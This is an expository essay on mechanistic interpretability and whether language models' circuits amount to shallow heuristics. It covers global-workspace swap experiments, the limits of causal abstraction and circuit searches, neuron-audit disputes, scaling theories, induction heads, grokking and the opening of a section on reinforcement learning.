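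An outside team repeated some of these tests on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. The translation tests worked, but the rhyme and arithmetic tests did not. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer directly worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the less interesting explanation remains possible for that model. The team suspects that its factual questions were too easy, and that a weaker model or mistakes in the set-up may explain the other failures. It still finds the main claim convincing.

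### One concept, many uses

If several circuits read the same representation, a single change to it should affect all of them. Researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" during prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that the edit would have changed at most one answer if the model had used a separate copy of the country for each kind of question.

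Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At the original strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 trials about countries and in none of those about numbers. Swaps tended to fail when the lens had shown the original concept only weakly. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the tokens for number words.

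The network's weights also favour the J-space. In the middle layers, the next MLP amplifies J-lens directions roughly ten times as much as random ones. A small group of attention heads specialises in copying J-space content between positions. When the researchers planted a concept in the activations and asked the model to report it, disabling these heads cut the success rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling other heads did not lower it.

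A shared representation greatly reduces the number of circuits a network needs. Suppose a model can recognise a country from 100 kinds of clue and answer 100 kinds of question about it. With a separate circuit for every combination, it would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 circuits. If every clue leads to the same representation and every question starts from it, 100 + 100 = 200 circuits are enough, and a newly learned clue immediately works with all the old questions. Block's conversation machine has no such shared representation, so a lookup table is a poor comparison for a network whose circuits combine in this way.

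### What the model can do without it

Much of what a language model does bypasses the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there while the model processed questions about a Spanish passage, it said the language was French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

Line lengths gave a similar result. A model that continues text with fixed-width lines must track how many characters it has used, but this count doesn't normally appear in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared there, and swapping one for another changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines. The model can evidently use the same information through a dedicated circuit or, to answer a question, through the J-space's shared format.

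A broader test suppressed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position over a band of layers, except those for tokens that the intact model was likely to output next. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance also fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 on several other tasks, including decoding shift ciphers, completing analogies, summarising, translating and writing sonnets. Answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a given passage were almost unaffected.

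Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a division between flexible and automatic processing, but the boundary is unclear. Performance on open-ended trivia questions fell sharply, even though many of them ask for a single fact. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest that one could define automatic tasks as those that don't need it, but then the claim that automatic processing bypasses the J-space would be true by definition.

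### A small workspace with a fixed number of layers

The J-space doesn't hold much. About 25 directions are active at a typical position, but many represent aspects of the same thing. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at once across all layers, and one or two in any single layer. The model could hold two concepts while copying a sentence with little loss. But when it had to compute 3² − 2 while holding another concept, the result appeared in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when it did the calculation alone. Attention partly compensates for this limit, because later positions can retrieve what earlier ones computed.

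Some of these limits may come from the lens rather than the network. The lens can only label concepts that have their own token, so "photosynthesis" appears as "phot". It lists "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate, and some of its lists make no sense to human readers. The researchers don't know how a concept gets into the J-space, and most of the network's computation takes place outside it.

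Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare the findings with the version of global workspace theory they helped develop for the brain. They consider the finding a landmark because it gives researchers a mechanistic version of the theory to test. They note that neither the architecture nor the training objective requires a workspace, and suggest that any system that must chain steps and reuse results may develop one. The J-space is already present after pretraining, so predicting text seems to be enough to produce it. This counts against the idea that training on text prediction can only add more isolated rules, although Gurnee and colleagues have not established when the J-space forms or how it changes with model size.

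Another parallel with the brain is that the contents behave somewhat like discrete symbols. When the researchers gave the model blends of two country names, early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from about 38% of the way through the network, the activations mostly settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this kind because a sudden, all-or-nothing transition marks conscious access in people. Discrete symbols would also help with reasoning, since small errors would accumulate less easily from step to step.

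The circuit that recognises a spider and the one that recalls its number of legs may both be simple rules. The "GLUT-of-circuits" view is compatible with these findings because it lets circuits use one another's outputs. The findings are harder to reconcile with a bag of independent heuristics whose outputs are added up. However, nearly all the swaps involved familiar concepts and questions. They show that the model can combine parts it already has, which is weaker than showing that it can reason about a subject for which it has learned no parts.

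The main difference from the brain, in Dehaene and Naccache's account, is that the brain's workspace runs in loops and can hold a thought for as long as needed. In a transformer, each reasoning step the model doesn't write out uses up some of a fixed number of layers. To take more steps than those layers allow, the model has to write something down and read it back. Suppressing the J-space hurt the model's performance on school mathematics problems far less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly.

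## How much of a model the known circuits explain

Researchers have found both small rules for arithmetic and circuits that plan the end of a rhyming line in language models. Either kind of circuit could be typical of the whole model or rare. The argument for a limit on scaling assumes that shallow circuits, like the arithmetic rules, are typical. This is hard to check because so much of any large model is still unexplained.

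### What the methods leave out

Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), which traced the rhyming couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku, gives the most direct estimate of coverage. It reports that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the graphs in that quarter showed planning. Even if they had all shown only shallow rules, the model could be using shallow rules on anywhere from 25% to 100% of the tested prompts. That range wouldn't carry over to everyday prompts, because the researchers chose the tested prompts themselves.

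Sparse autoencoders lose some of the information a model uses to predict text. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced the real activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

That can be a small change in loss. If loss fell as compute to the power 0.05, a tenfold cut would raise it by a factor of

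10^0.05 ≈ 1.12

or 12%. A dictionary could therefore capture most of what a model does on an average token and still lose the equivalent of a tenfold increase in compute. For an argument about scaling this is an awkward thing to lose, because the question is what such increases add.

Nobody knows what the unexplained part consists of. It may be more features of the familiar kind, each too rare for the dictionary to include, or computation that doesn't divide into sparse features. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah of Anthropic as suggesting that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

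### Several explanations for one behaviour

Even a behaviour that researchers have traced completely may have more than one correct explanation. For example, exclusive-or is true when exactly one of A and B is true. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two methods always give the same output but use different intermediate values. When A and B are both true, the first method's intermediate values ("A or B" and "both A and B") are true, and the second's ("A without B" and "B without A") are false.

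Researchers can test competing explanations of a network by changing its intermediate values and checking which explanation predicts the result. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested how far such criteria narrow down the possible explanations, using simple logical functions and networks small enough to list every candidate. They found that several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and more than one algorithm matched the same network when intermediate values were changed.

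*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about causal abstraction, a common way of matching a network to an algorithm. The researcher writes down an algorithm with an intermediate variable v and looks for the place where the network stores v. To test a candidate place, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies the value at that place from the second run into the first. If the match is right, the network's answer should change exactly as the algorithm's does when v is swapped in the same way.

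A network need not store v in particular neurons, so researchers first re-express the activations in other coordinates with an invertible function φ, the alignment map. The activations after the swap are

h′ = φ⁻¹( φ(h₁), with the coordinates for v taken from φ(h₂) )

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two inputs. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The proof makes some fairly mild assumptions:

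- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Every possible output results from some setting of each layer's activations.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable.

If the activations still contain the whole input, the map φ can compute any variable from them. If every output is reachable, φ⁻¹ can produce activations that make the network give whatever answer the algorithm requires. The map then does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

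The experiments went further than the theorem and included networks that can't do the task. In one task, a text introduces Juana and Kristi, Kristi gives something away, and the model should name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. An eight-layer nonlinear map matched Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to solve the task at around step 3,000. The match was perfect even for networks with random weights. The two smallest Pythia models, which never learned the task, could also be matched to the algorithm, though less accurately after training than before it.

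Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, so restricting the maps to linear ones does help separate networks that have learned something from networks that haven't. The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting.

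The arithmetic studies are fairly safe from this problem because they examined single neurons and simple fitted shapes. But simple maps miss any information that the network stores in a more complicated way. Researchers who allow complicated maps risk finding algorithms that aren't there, and there is no accepted limit on how complicated a map can be. Sparse autoencoders need similar care, because the usual summary scores often can't show whether a dictionary has captured anything the network learned.

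This also weakens the premise's description of circuits as heuristics. The arithmetic neurons can be described both as separate rules and as parts of a clock algorithm, so how many known circuits count as heuristics depends on which description the researchers were looking for.

### Where researchers look

Activation patching is easiest when the answer is a single token, and the arithmetic and chess studies both used problems with one clear answer. Barez and colleagues note that many studies judge a model's behaviour by the next token it predicts.

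These are sensible choices, but together they act as a filter. Imagine a model in which half the mechanisms are short rules and half are long procedures, and suppose researchers can decipher 60% of the rules but only 3% of the procedures. Of the mechanisms they succeed in explaining, the share that are short rules is

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 95%

The percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The example shows that a catalogue can consist almost entirely of short rules even when they make up only half of the model.

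Researchers have also been selective about which networks they study. Most of the detailed circuits come from simpler networks that lack the routing used in many current models. These models replace each MLP with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each activation. Barez and colleagues give a range of eight to 256 or more experts per layer. Patching an activation in such a model can change which experts the later layers use, which makes it hard to separate the activation's own effect from the effect of the rerouting.

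Selection can also favour complex mechanisms, because researchers look for impressive ones, and finding that a model plans a rhyme makes a better paper than finding that it doesn't. So neither the published examples of planning nor the published heuristics are a random sample.

### One token at a time

If a model works out 226 − 68 in writing, an attribution graph for the last token would start from text that already contains the intermediate result, 166. It would show a small subtraction, perhaps done by the same sort of neurons as before. Graphs for the other steps would look much the same. The computation that led the model to split 68 into 60 and 8 would not appear in the last token's graph, because it happened several forward passes earlier.

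Someone who watched a person do long multiplication but saw only single steps would have the same trouble. Each step is either a small addition or a fact recalled from the times table. The general procedure is in the order of the steps and in what the person writes down between them.

A model that reasons for 5,000 tokens makes 5,000 forward passes, and each graph covers one of them. So finding heuristics inside a pass doesn't show that the whole process is a heuristic. It doesn't rule that out either, because some circuit in each pass has to determine the next step and can get it wrong, as happened in the column-by-column addition test. To learn whether a model follows a procedure over a long text, researchers have to study the sequence of passes.

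### The dispute over "already clean" networks

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that neurons are mostly readable as they are, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to have several unrelated functions. If this is right, researchers could explain much more of a model, because they could study the network itself instead of a dictionary that approximates it.

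The best-known such neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which many researchers took as evidence that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V as their common feature.

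A retraining experiment is better evidence than one reinterpreted neuron. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, and could then easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If superposition explained why the original neurons were hard to interpret, neurons in the smaller versions should have combined unrelated concepts.

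In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, interpretable. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata examined a new random sample of 500 of its neurons and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, the figure was roughly 90% of neuron poles, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity.

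Sampling error is not the main worry. For 70% of 500 neurons it is about

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.04

or four percentage points either way. The definition matters far more. GPT-2 XL did not change between the two audits, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. thezvi likewise warns against treating the step from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

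Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single function. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and treats the later meanings as offshoots of the first, though a stricter judge could count two or three functions. In other cases, the tool made a neuron's functions seem unrelated. For example, it looked only at the text before a Titanic neuron's activations, but the neuron was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

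Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but "not a significant update" to the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. He also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does, since an innocent-looking neuron may have a different role in combination with others. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

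Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Labelling every neuron in Llama3-8B takes 458,752 labels, but those neurons form about 10¹¹ pairs, not counting larger groups. Someone could know what activates nearly every neuron and still understand very little of what the neurons do together. Cammarata accepts that how much these combinations matter is an open question.

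Readable neurons don't by themselves show how limited a model is. Every logic gate in a computer's processor has one clear job, and so does every entry in Block's list of conversations. Both would score 100% in an audit of this kind, yet the processor can run any program that fits in memory, while the list can only return stored replies. The difference is in how the parts connect. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata, who prefers to think of neurons as "control flow", meaning that a neuron often controls which other parts of the network take effect. If that is right, a list of what each neuron detects leaves out much of what gives the network its abilities.

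The essay could still matter a great deal in practice. If most neurons are readable, researchers and AI agents could trace far more circuits than they have so far, including ones that are hard to read today.

### Finding a mechanism and failing to find one

A tested circuit can show that a mechanism exists. One good case, such as the swap of "fight" for "light" in the rhyming couplet, refutes the claim that training on text can produce only rules that link recent tokens to the next one. It also shows that the architecture can express that mechanism and that training found it. The evidence is strongest when researchers intervene on the original model, use a simple map, and find that a random change of the same size has no such effect.

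A failed search, like Dalton's attempt to flip a carry, proves much less, because the mechanism may be somewhere the search didn't reach. The problem is worse when researchers search a replacement model, because two networks can produce the same output by different methods. Barez and colleagues give the example of a search for circuits that produce deception. Finding none in the replacement doesn't show that the original has none. The replacement may also contain circuits that the original lacks, so researchers have to confirm any positive result in the original.

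How much a failed search should count depends on how often the same search succeeds when the mechanism is there. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has the mechanism, and d the probability that the search would detect it. If the search never gives a false alarm, then after a failure

P(present | not found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If a model has a 50% chance of containing a mechanism, and a search has an 80% chance of finding the mechanism when it is present, a failed search lowers the probability that the model contains it to 17%. If the search has only a 10% chance of finding it, a failed search lowers that probability only to 47%. Researchers can estimate a search's detection rate by running it on networks built to contain a known algorithm. The estimate may be too high for a large language model, where the mechanism could be more spread out than in a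 network built for the test.

This asymmetry makes the second premise hard to establish from circuits. People who deny a limit need only one good counterexample for each mechanism that training supposedly can't produce, but people who expect a limit need a claim about most of the model, including the parts nobody has analyzed. They may still be right, and they could support the claim without analyzing every circuit, either with a proof about the architecture or with measurements of how performance changes with scale.

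They could also narrow it to the circuits behind one named capability. Researchers could then draw prompts at random from tasks that need the capability, as the GPT-2 XL audit drew neurons, and report both the prompts they explained and those they didn't. Optimists would need the same kind of sample before they could say that a model that plans the end of a rhyme also plans in most of what it does.

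## What more scale does to circuits

Even a complete catalogue of the circuits in today's models wouldn't show what a larger model will contain. The larger model might have more circuits of the same kind, do the same things with fewer errors, or replace many special rules with one general procedure, and any of these changes would lower the loss. The argument for a limit applies to future models only if its third premise is true, that more training of the same kind produces more circuits of the same kind.

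### Skills in order of frequency

One theory of scaling takes the premise almost literally. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that what a network learns comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A unit may be a fact, a skill or an algorithm, and a network either has it or doesn't. Networks learn the most useful units first, so the only effect of scale is to add more of them. The share of predictions that use the k-th unit falls as a power of k:

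p(k) ∝ 1 / k^(1+α)

A power law for the loss follows in a few lines. Suppose each prediction depends on one unit, and learning that unit lowers the loss on such predictions from b to a. A network with the first n units still has the higher loss whenever a prediction needs a later unit, so its average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …] ≈ a + c / n^α

where c is a constant. The sum in brackets is roughly the area under the frequency curve beyond n, which shrinks as 1/n^α. If every unit takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, and the loss falls as a power of model size.

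With α = 0.1, ten times as many units multiply the reducible loss (the part above a) by

10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79

which is a cut of about a fifth. Halving it takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many units. These are steeply diminishing returns, but there is no ceiling, because the next unit always helps a little and the reducible loss can get as close to zero as one likes. For a skill that text very rarely calls for, the model implies a limit of efficiency. A skill that never helps to predict the training text has no place in the sequence, so the model gives no forecast for it.

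Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Small networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. A smooth scaling curve can therefore be the average of many abrupt changes.

The evidence from real language is weaker. Across the six smallest of seven Pythia models, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model was off the curve. To look for units, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those with similar gradients (the directions in which training would adjust the parameters). One group contained continuations of numbered sequences. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with a predicted 1.08. On most tokens the loss improved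 at several model sizes, so the theory fits only if most predictions draw on several units. The researchers accept that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that scaling might change what networks learn instead of just adding to it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

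Even if the theory is right, it gives little support to the pessimists, because the additional units can be algorithms rather than heuristics.

### More skills or less interference

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, derive a power law without assuming that larger models learn more skills. Their toy network has to store many features in a vector with only m entries and then recover them. With strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, the network stores the most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss then depends on how often the ignored features occur, much as in the quantization model. When training instead encourages superposition, the network stores all the features but they interfere with one another. The squared overlap between nearly perpendicular vectors in m dimensions is typically about 1/m, so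 over a wide range of feature frequencies

loss from interference ∝ 1/m

The researchers checked this on four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as m to the power −0.91, close to the predicted −1. They measured overlap between token vectors, which far outnumber the dimensions. Cammarata's doubts about superposition concern neurons, so they don't directly affect this result.

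On this account, a wider network represents the same features as a narrower one with less interference between them, without adding heuristics or a new mechanism. But the toy network leaves out the transformer layers, where the circuits are, and Liu and colleagues expect the layers' share of the loss to become important above 70 billion parameters. They also think scaling by width is reaching its limits because it is inefficient. In DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grew roughly as the width to the power 2.5, so doubling the width to halve the interference takes almost six times as many parameters.

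The expected returns depend a good deal on how one fits the loss curve. Michaud and colleagues fitted the whole loss, while the Chinchilla fit first separates out the part that no model could remove and gives a model-size exponent of about 0.35. At that exponent, ten times as many parameters would cut the reducible loss by 55%, compared with 17% at 0.083. Neither figure shows what changed inside the network, because both theories produce power laws, one by adding skills and the other by reducing interference. A falling loss curve therefore can't settle the third premise.

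### How many circuits fit

If larger networks do learn more circuits, they need room for them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks whose features are either on or off, with only a few on at a time. One task is to compute "A and B" for every pair of features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. The researchers instead connect each neuron to a random subset of features and make it respond when at least two of them are on. They then check whether A and B are both on by averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both. Other features sometimes activate those neurons too, but the average error stays small because so few features are on.

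Errors would build up over many layers, so the construction alternates these layers with error-correcting ones. A network of width d can then emulate a logic circuit with about

d^1.5

gates in each layer, and the circuit can be very deep if the network is twice as deep. For GPT-3's width of 12,288, this comes to about 1.4 million gates per layer, though the theorem ignores logarithmic factors that could change the figure a lot. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use a different method, whose capacity *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes as nearly d². Doubling the width therefore multiplies the number of gates by somewhere between 2.8 and almost 4, while the number of parameters per layer goes up fourfold.

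This has mixed implications for the "GLUT-of-circuits" view, as its originator recognises. Capacity grows faster than width, but only as a power of it, whereas the number of possible histories of the world grows exponentially. However, that shortage matters only if each history needs its own circuit, as in Block's conversation machine.

These theorems describe what a network could compute with suitable weights. Hänni and colleagues warn that real features may not be binary or rarely active, and *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that trained networks need not use such constructions. The theorems remove one simple reason to expect a limit, that a network runs out of room for circuits as it grows, but they don't show whether training fills that room with narrow rules or general ones. They also add a reason to distrust probes, because a probe can read the "and" of any pair of features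 from a wide enough network with random weights, even though nothing in the network uses it.

### Induction heads

The induction circuit, which completes "Mr D" with "urs" when "Mr Dursley" appeared earlier in the text, is the best-documented case in which training produced a new kind of mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and the loss curve has a bump at that point. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) places this period at around 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

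During the same period, the models acquired most of their ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured this ability by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. At every model size, the difference was below 0.15 nats before the change and about 0.4 afterwards. (A nat is the unit of loss under natural logarithms, and 0.4 nats corresponds to giving the right token about 1.5 times the probability.) When changes to the architecture made the induction heads form at a different time, the improvement shifted with them. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability, but for large models the evidence that induction heads account for most of it is only correlational.

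Induction circuits apply a general rule that can displace narrower ones. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes small transformers in which first-layer heads lowered the loss early in training, perhaps by linking particular pairs of tokens to a likely next token. After induction heads formed in the second layer, cutting the first layer's direct connection to the output reduced accuracy by only 0.01%.

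So the third premise is false as a universal claim. A defender can reply that induction needs only two heads and appears very early, so it doesn't show that larger general mechanisms keep appearing later. The training needed to find such mechanisms may also grow quickly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified setting, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length quadruples that time. The graph-search experiments had a similar problem with larger graphs.

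### From memorising to computing

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later starts to solve new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network made 40,000 passes through 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others until, after about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

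The finished network adds by rotation, like the clocks in Llama but more cleanly, using five frequencies. Removing those five reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This let the researchers track the rotation circuit earlier in training, by measuring the loss with only the five frequencies or with everything except them. The circuit had been growing steadily long before test accuracy changed. The sudden improvement came at the end, when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the network did not grok.

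A common explanation is that two circuits compete, and weight decay favours the one that needs less total weight. A memorising circuit needs more weight for every example it stores, whereas a general circuit needs the same weight however many examples there are. If each memorised sum needed one unit of weight and rotation needed 500 (both figures are invented), rotation would need less weight for any training set of more than 500 sums. Barez and colleagues report that this account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising after further training on too little data. They also cite grokking on tasks other than arithmetic.

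There is little evidence of such a switch in the pretraining of large models. The conditions are quite different, since a language model sees most of its text once or a few times, not thousands of times. The arithmetic heuristics in Pythia-6.9B developed gradually instead.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) examines how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets at all 154 of its public checkpoints. The textbook method keeps a stack of open brackets and closes the latest one first. The model has a five-stage circuit for the task, but it learned the task gradually and only partly. Its final accuracy was 59.5%, though in most of its errors it predicted an opening bracket, which is usually also legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time. Kendiukhov describes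 a similar pattern for new facts, where a rough circuit forms quickly and further training makes it more efficient.

None of these cases is a switch from memorising to a general method, but gradual improvement doesn't rule one out. The rotation circuit also grew gradually, and a language model learns so many skills at different times that averaging across them could hide any individual switches.

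### One circuit at several sizes

The most direct test of the third premise would be to find the circuit for one capability in a small model and compare it with the circuits for the same capability in larger ones. Few studies do anything like this. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, throughout 300 billion tokens of training. In one task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and a third group copies the remaining name.

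All the models with at least 160 million parameters used roughly these steps, and kept using them for the rest of training after the circuit formed. Some individual heads stopped contributing, and others then performed the same functions. Larger models had more components in their circuits, and the correlation between model size and number of components was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task.

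This is roughly what the third premise predicts, with more parts doing the same thing. But the researchers chose tasks that even small models can learn, and nearly all the models performed equally well, so a better mechanism would have had little room to improve performance. Tigges and colleagues warn that the pattern may differ on harder tasks, which allow more varied algorithms.

It isn't clear that larger models generally have larger circuits. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) counted the attention heads one must disable to do 80% of the possible damage to a model's induction ability.

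| Model | Heads disabled |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to the Qwen models' attention design, in which several heads share the same keys and values. The two families also differ in training data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. The counts also depend on the method used. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which selects heads by their attention patterns, finds 11 induction heads in Pythia-410M and only three in Pythia-1B.

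Venkatesh found that disabling the attention heads in the first layer of Qwen2.5 cut accuracy on factual recall by 36% in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, but by 97% in the one with 1.5 billion and 93% in the one with 7 billion. The two larger models evidently route facts differently than the smallest does, though this doesn't show that they use a more general method.

A circuit can also change its parts without changing what it does, so counting which heads survive is a poor way to tell whether the mechanism has changed. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three models with about a billion active parameters at ten checkpoints each. Two-thirds of the final induction heads were already in place after 0.3–2% of training. But many other early heads later lost the role and new ones joined, so only about a third of the heads that appeared in either the early or the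 final circuit appeared in both.

None of these studies traced a circuit in a model with more than about seven billion parameters, or for a capability that only large models have. Those are the cases that matter for the argument about limits, and the third premise is almost untested in them.

### Does training prefer narrow rules?

With so little direct evidence, much of the case for the third premise rests on the argument that a narrow rule lowers the loss immediately, while a partly formed general procedure may not. The quantization model allows a rough comparison. Suppose a general rule covers 1,000 rare cases, each arising in one prediction in a billion. It is then useful in one prediction in a million, and with α = 0.1 it is learned about 500 times earlier in the sequence than a special rule for any one case. This favours the general rule, but if special rules already handle nine-tenths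 of those predictions, the general rule has only a tenth of its value left and is learned about eight times later than it otherwise would be. Michaud and colleagues treat the units as independent, which leaves out this kind of competition.

The reply is that training also has a bias towards simplicity. Singular learning theory, the mathematical framework that Ji and colleagues test, gives one version of it. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of a solution's loss shrinks roughly as

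ε^λ

where λ, the learning coefficient, measures how many directions in the space of weights the data pin down. A procedure that many cases share should pin down fewer weights than a separate rule for each case. If λ were 5 for the shared procedure and 50 for the separate rules, then at ε = 0.01 the volumes would be 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A random choice among settings that fit the data would almost certainly land on the shared procedure.

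Gradient descent, however, moves downhill from one starting point rather than picking solutions at random, so it may reach the separate rules first and stay there. A solution that is simple for a transformer may also look complicated to a person, as in OthelloGPT. Researchers also can't yet use the theory to identify which mechanism a network has learned. In Pythia-1B, changes in how tightly the data constrained a component correlated with changes in its effect on the bracket task (median 0.51), but this was largely a trend across the whole model.

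Grokking is a more direct answer to the objection about half-built procedures, because the rotation circuit did grow bit by bit while the model still relied mostly on memorised answers. The circuit needed pressure from weight decay to replace memorisation. In pretraining, the amount of data may provide some of that pressure. One of the models in Xu's study, OLMo 1B, trained on about three trillion tokens, or about 3,000 per parameter, far more than it could memorise. More data for a model of the same size should make shared procedures more useful, while more parameters for the same data should make it easier to keep separate rules. Developers usually increase both together, so the two effects may roughly cancel out.

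## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

Most of the evidence on how circuits change with further training comes from pretraining. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a model learns from its own graded attempts, may work differently. If RLVR only makes the model use its existing circuits more often, then more training at this stage produces no new circuits, which is a stronger claim than the third premise.

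The learning rule gives some reason to expect that. GRPO, a common algorithm for RLVR, compares a model's attempts at the same problem. In the notation of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), simplified a little, attempt i gets the score

A(i) = (R(i) − mean) / standard deviation

where R(i) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group of attempts. The score sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages the attempt. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and each failure about −0.4. If all eight fail, no attempt differs from the mean, and the model learns nothing from the problem. When a model solves a problem only once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a success to learn from.

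### One attempt or a hundred

To find out whether a trained model can solve problems that the base model (the same model before reinforcement learning) could not, researchers usually measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

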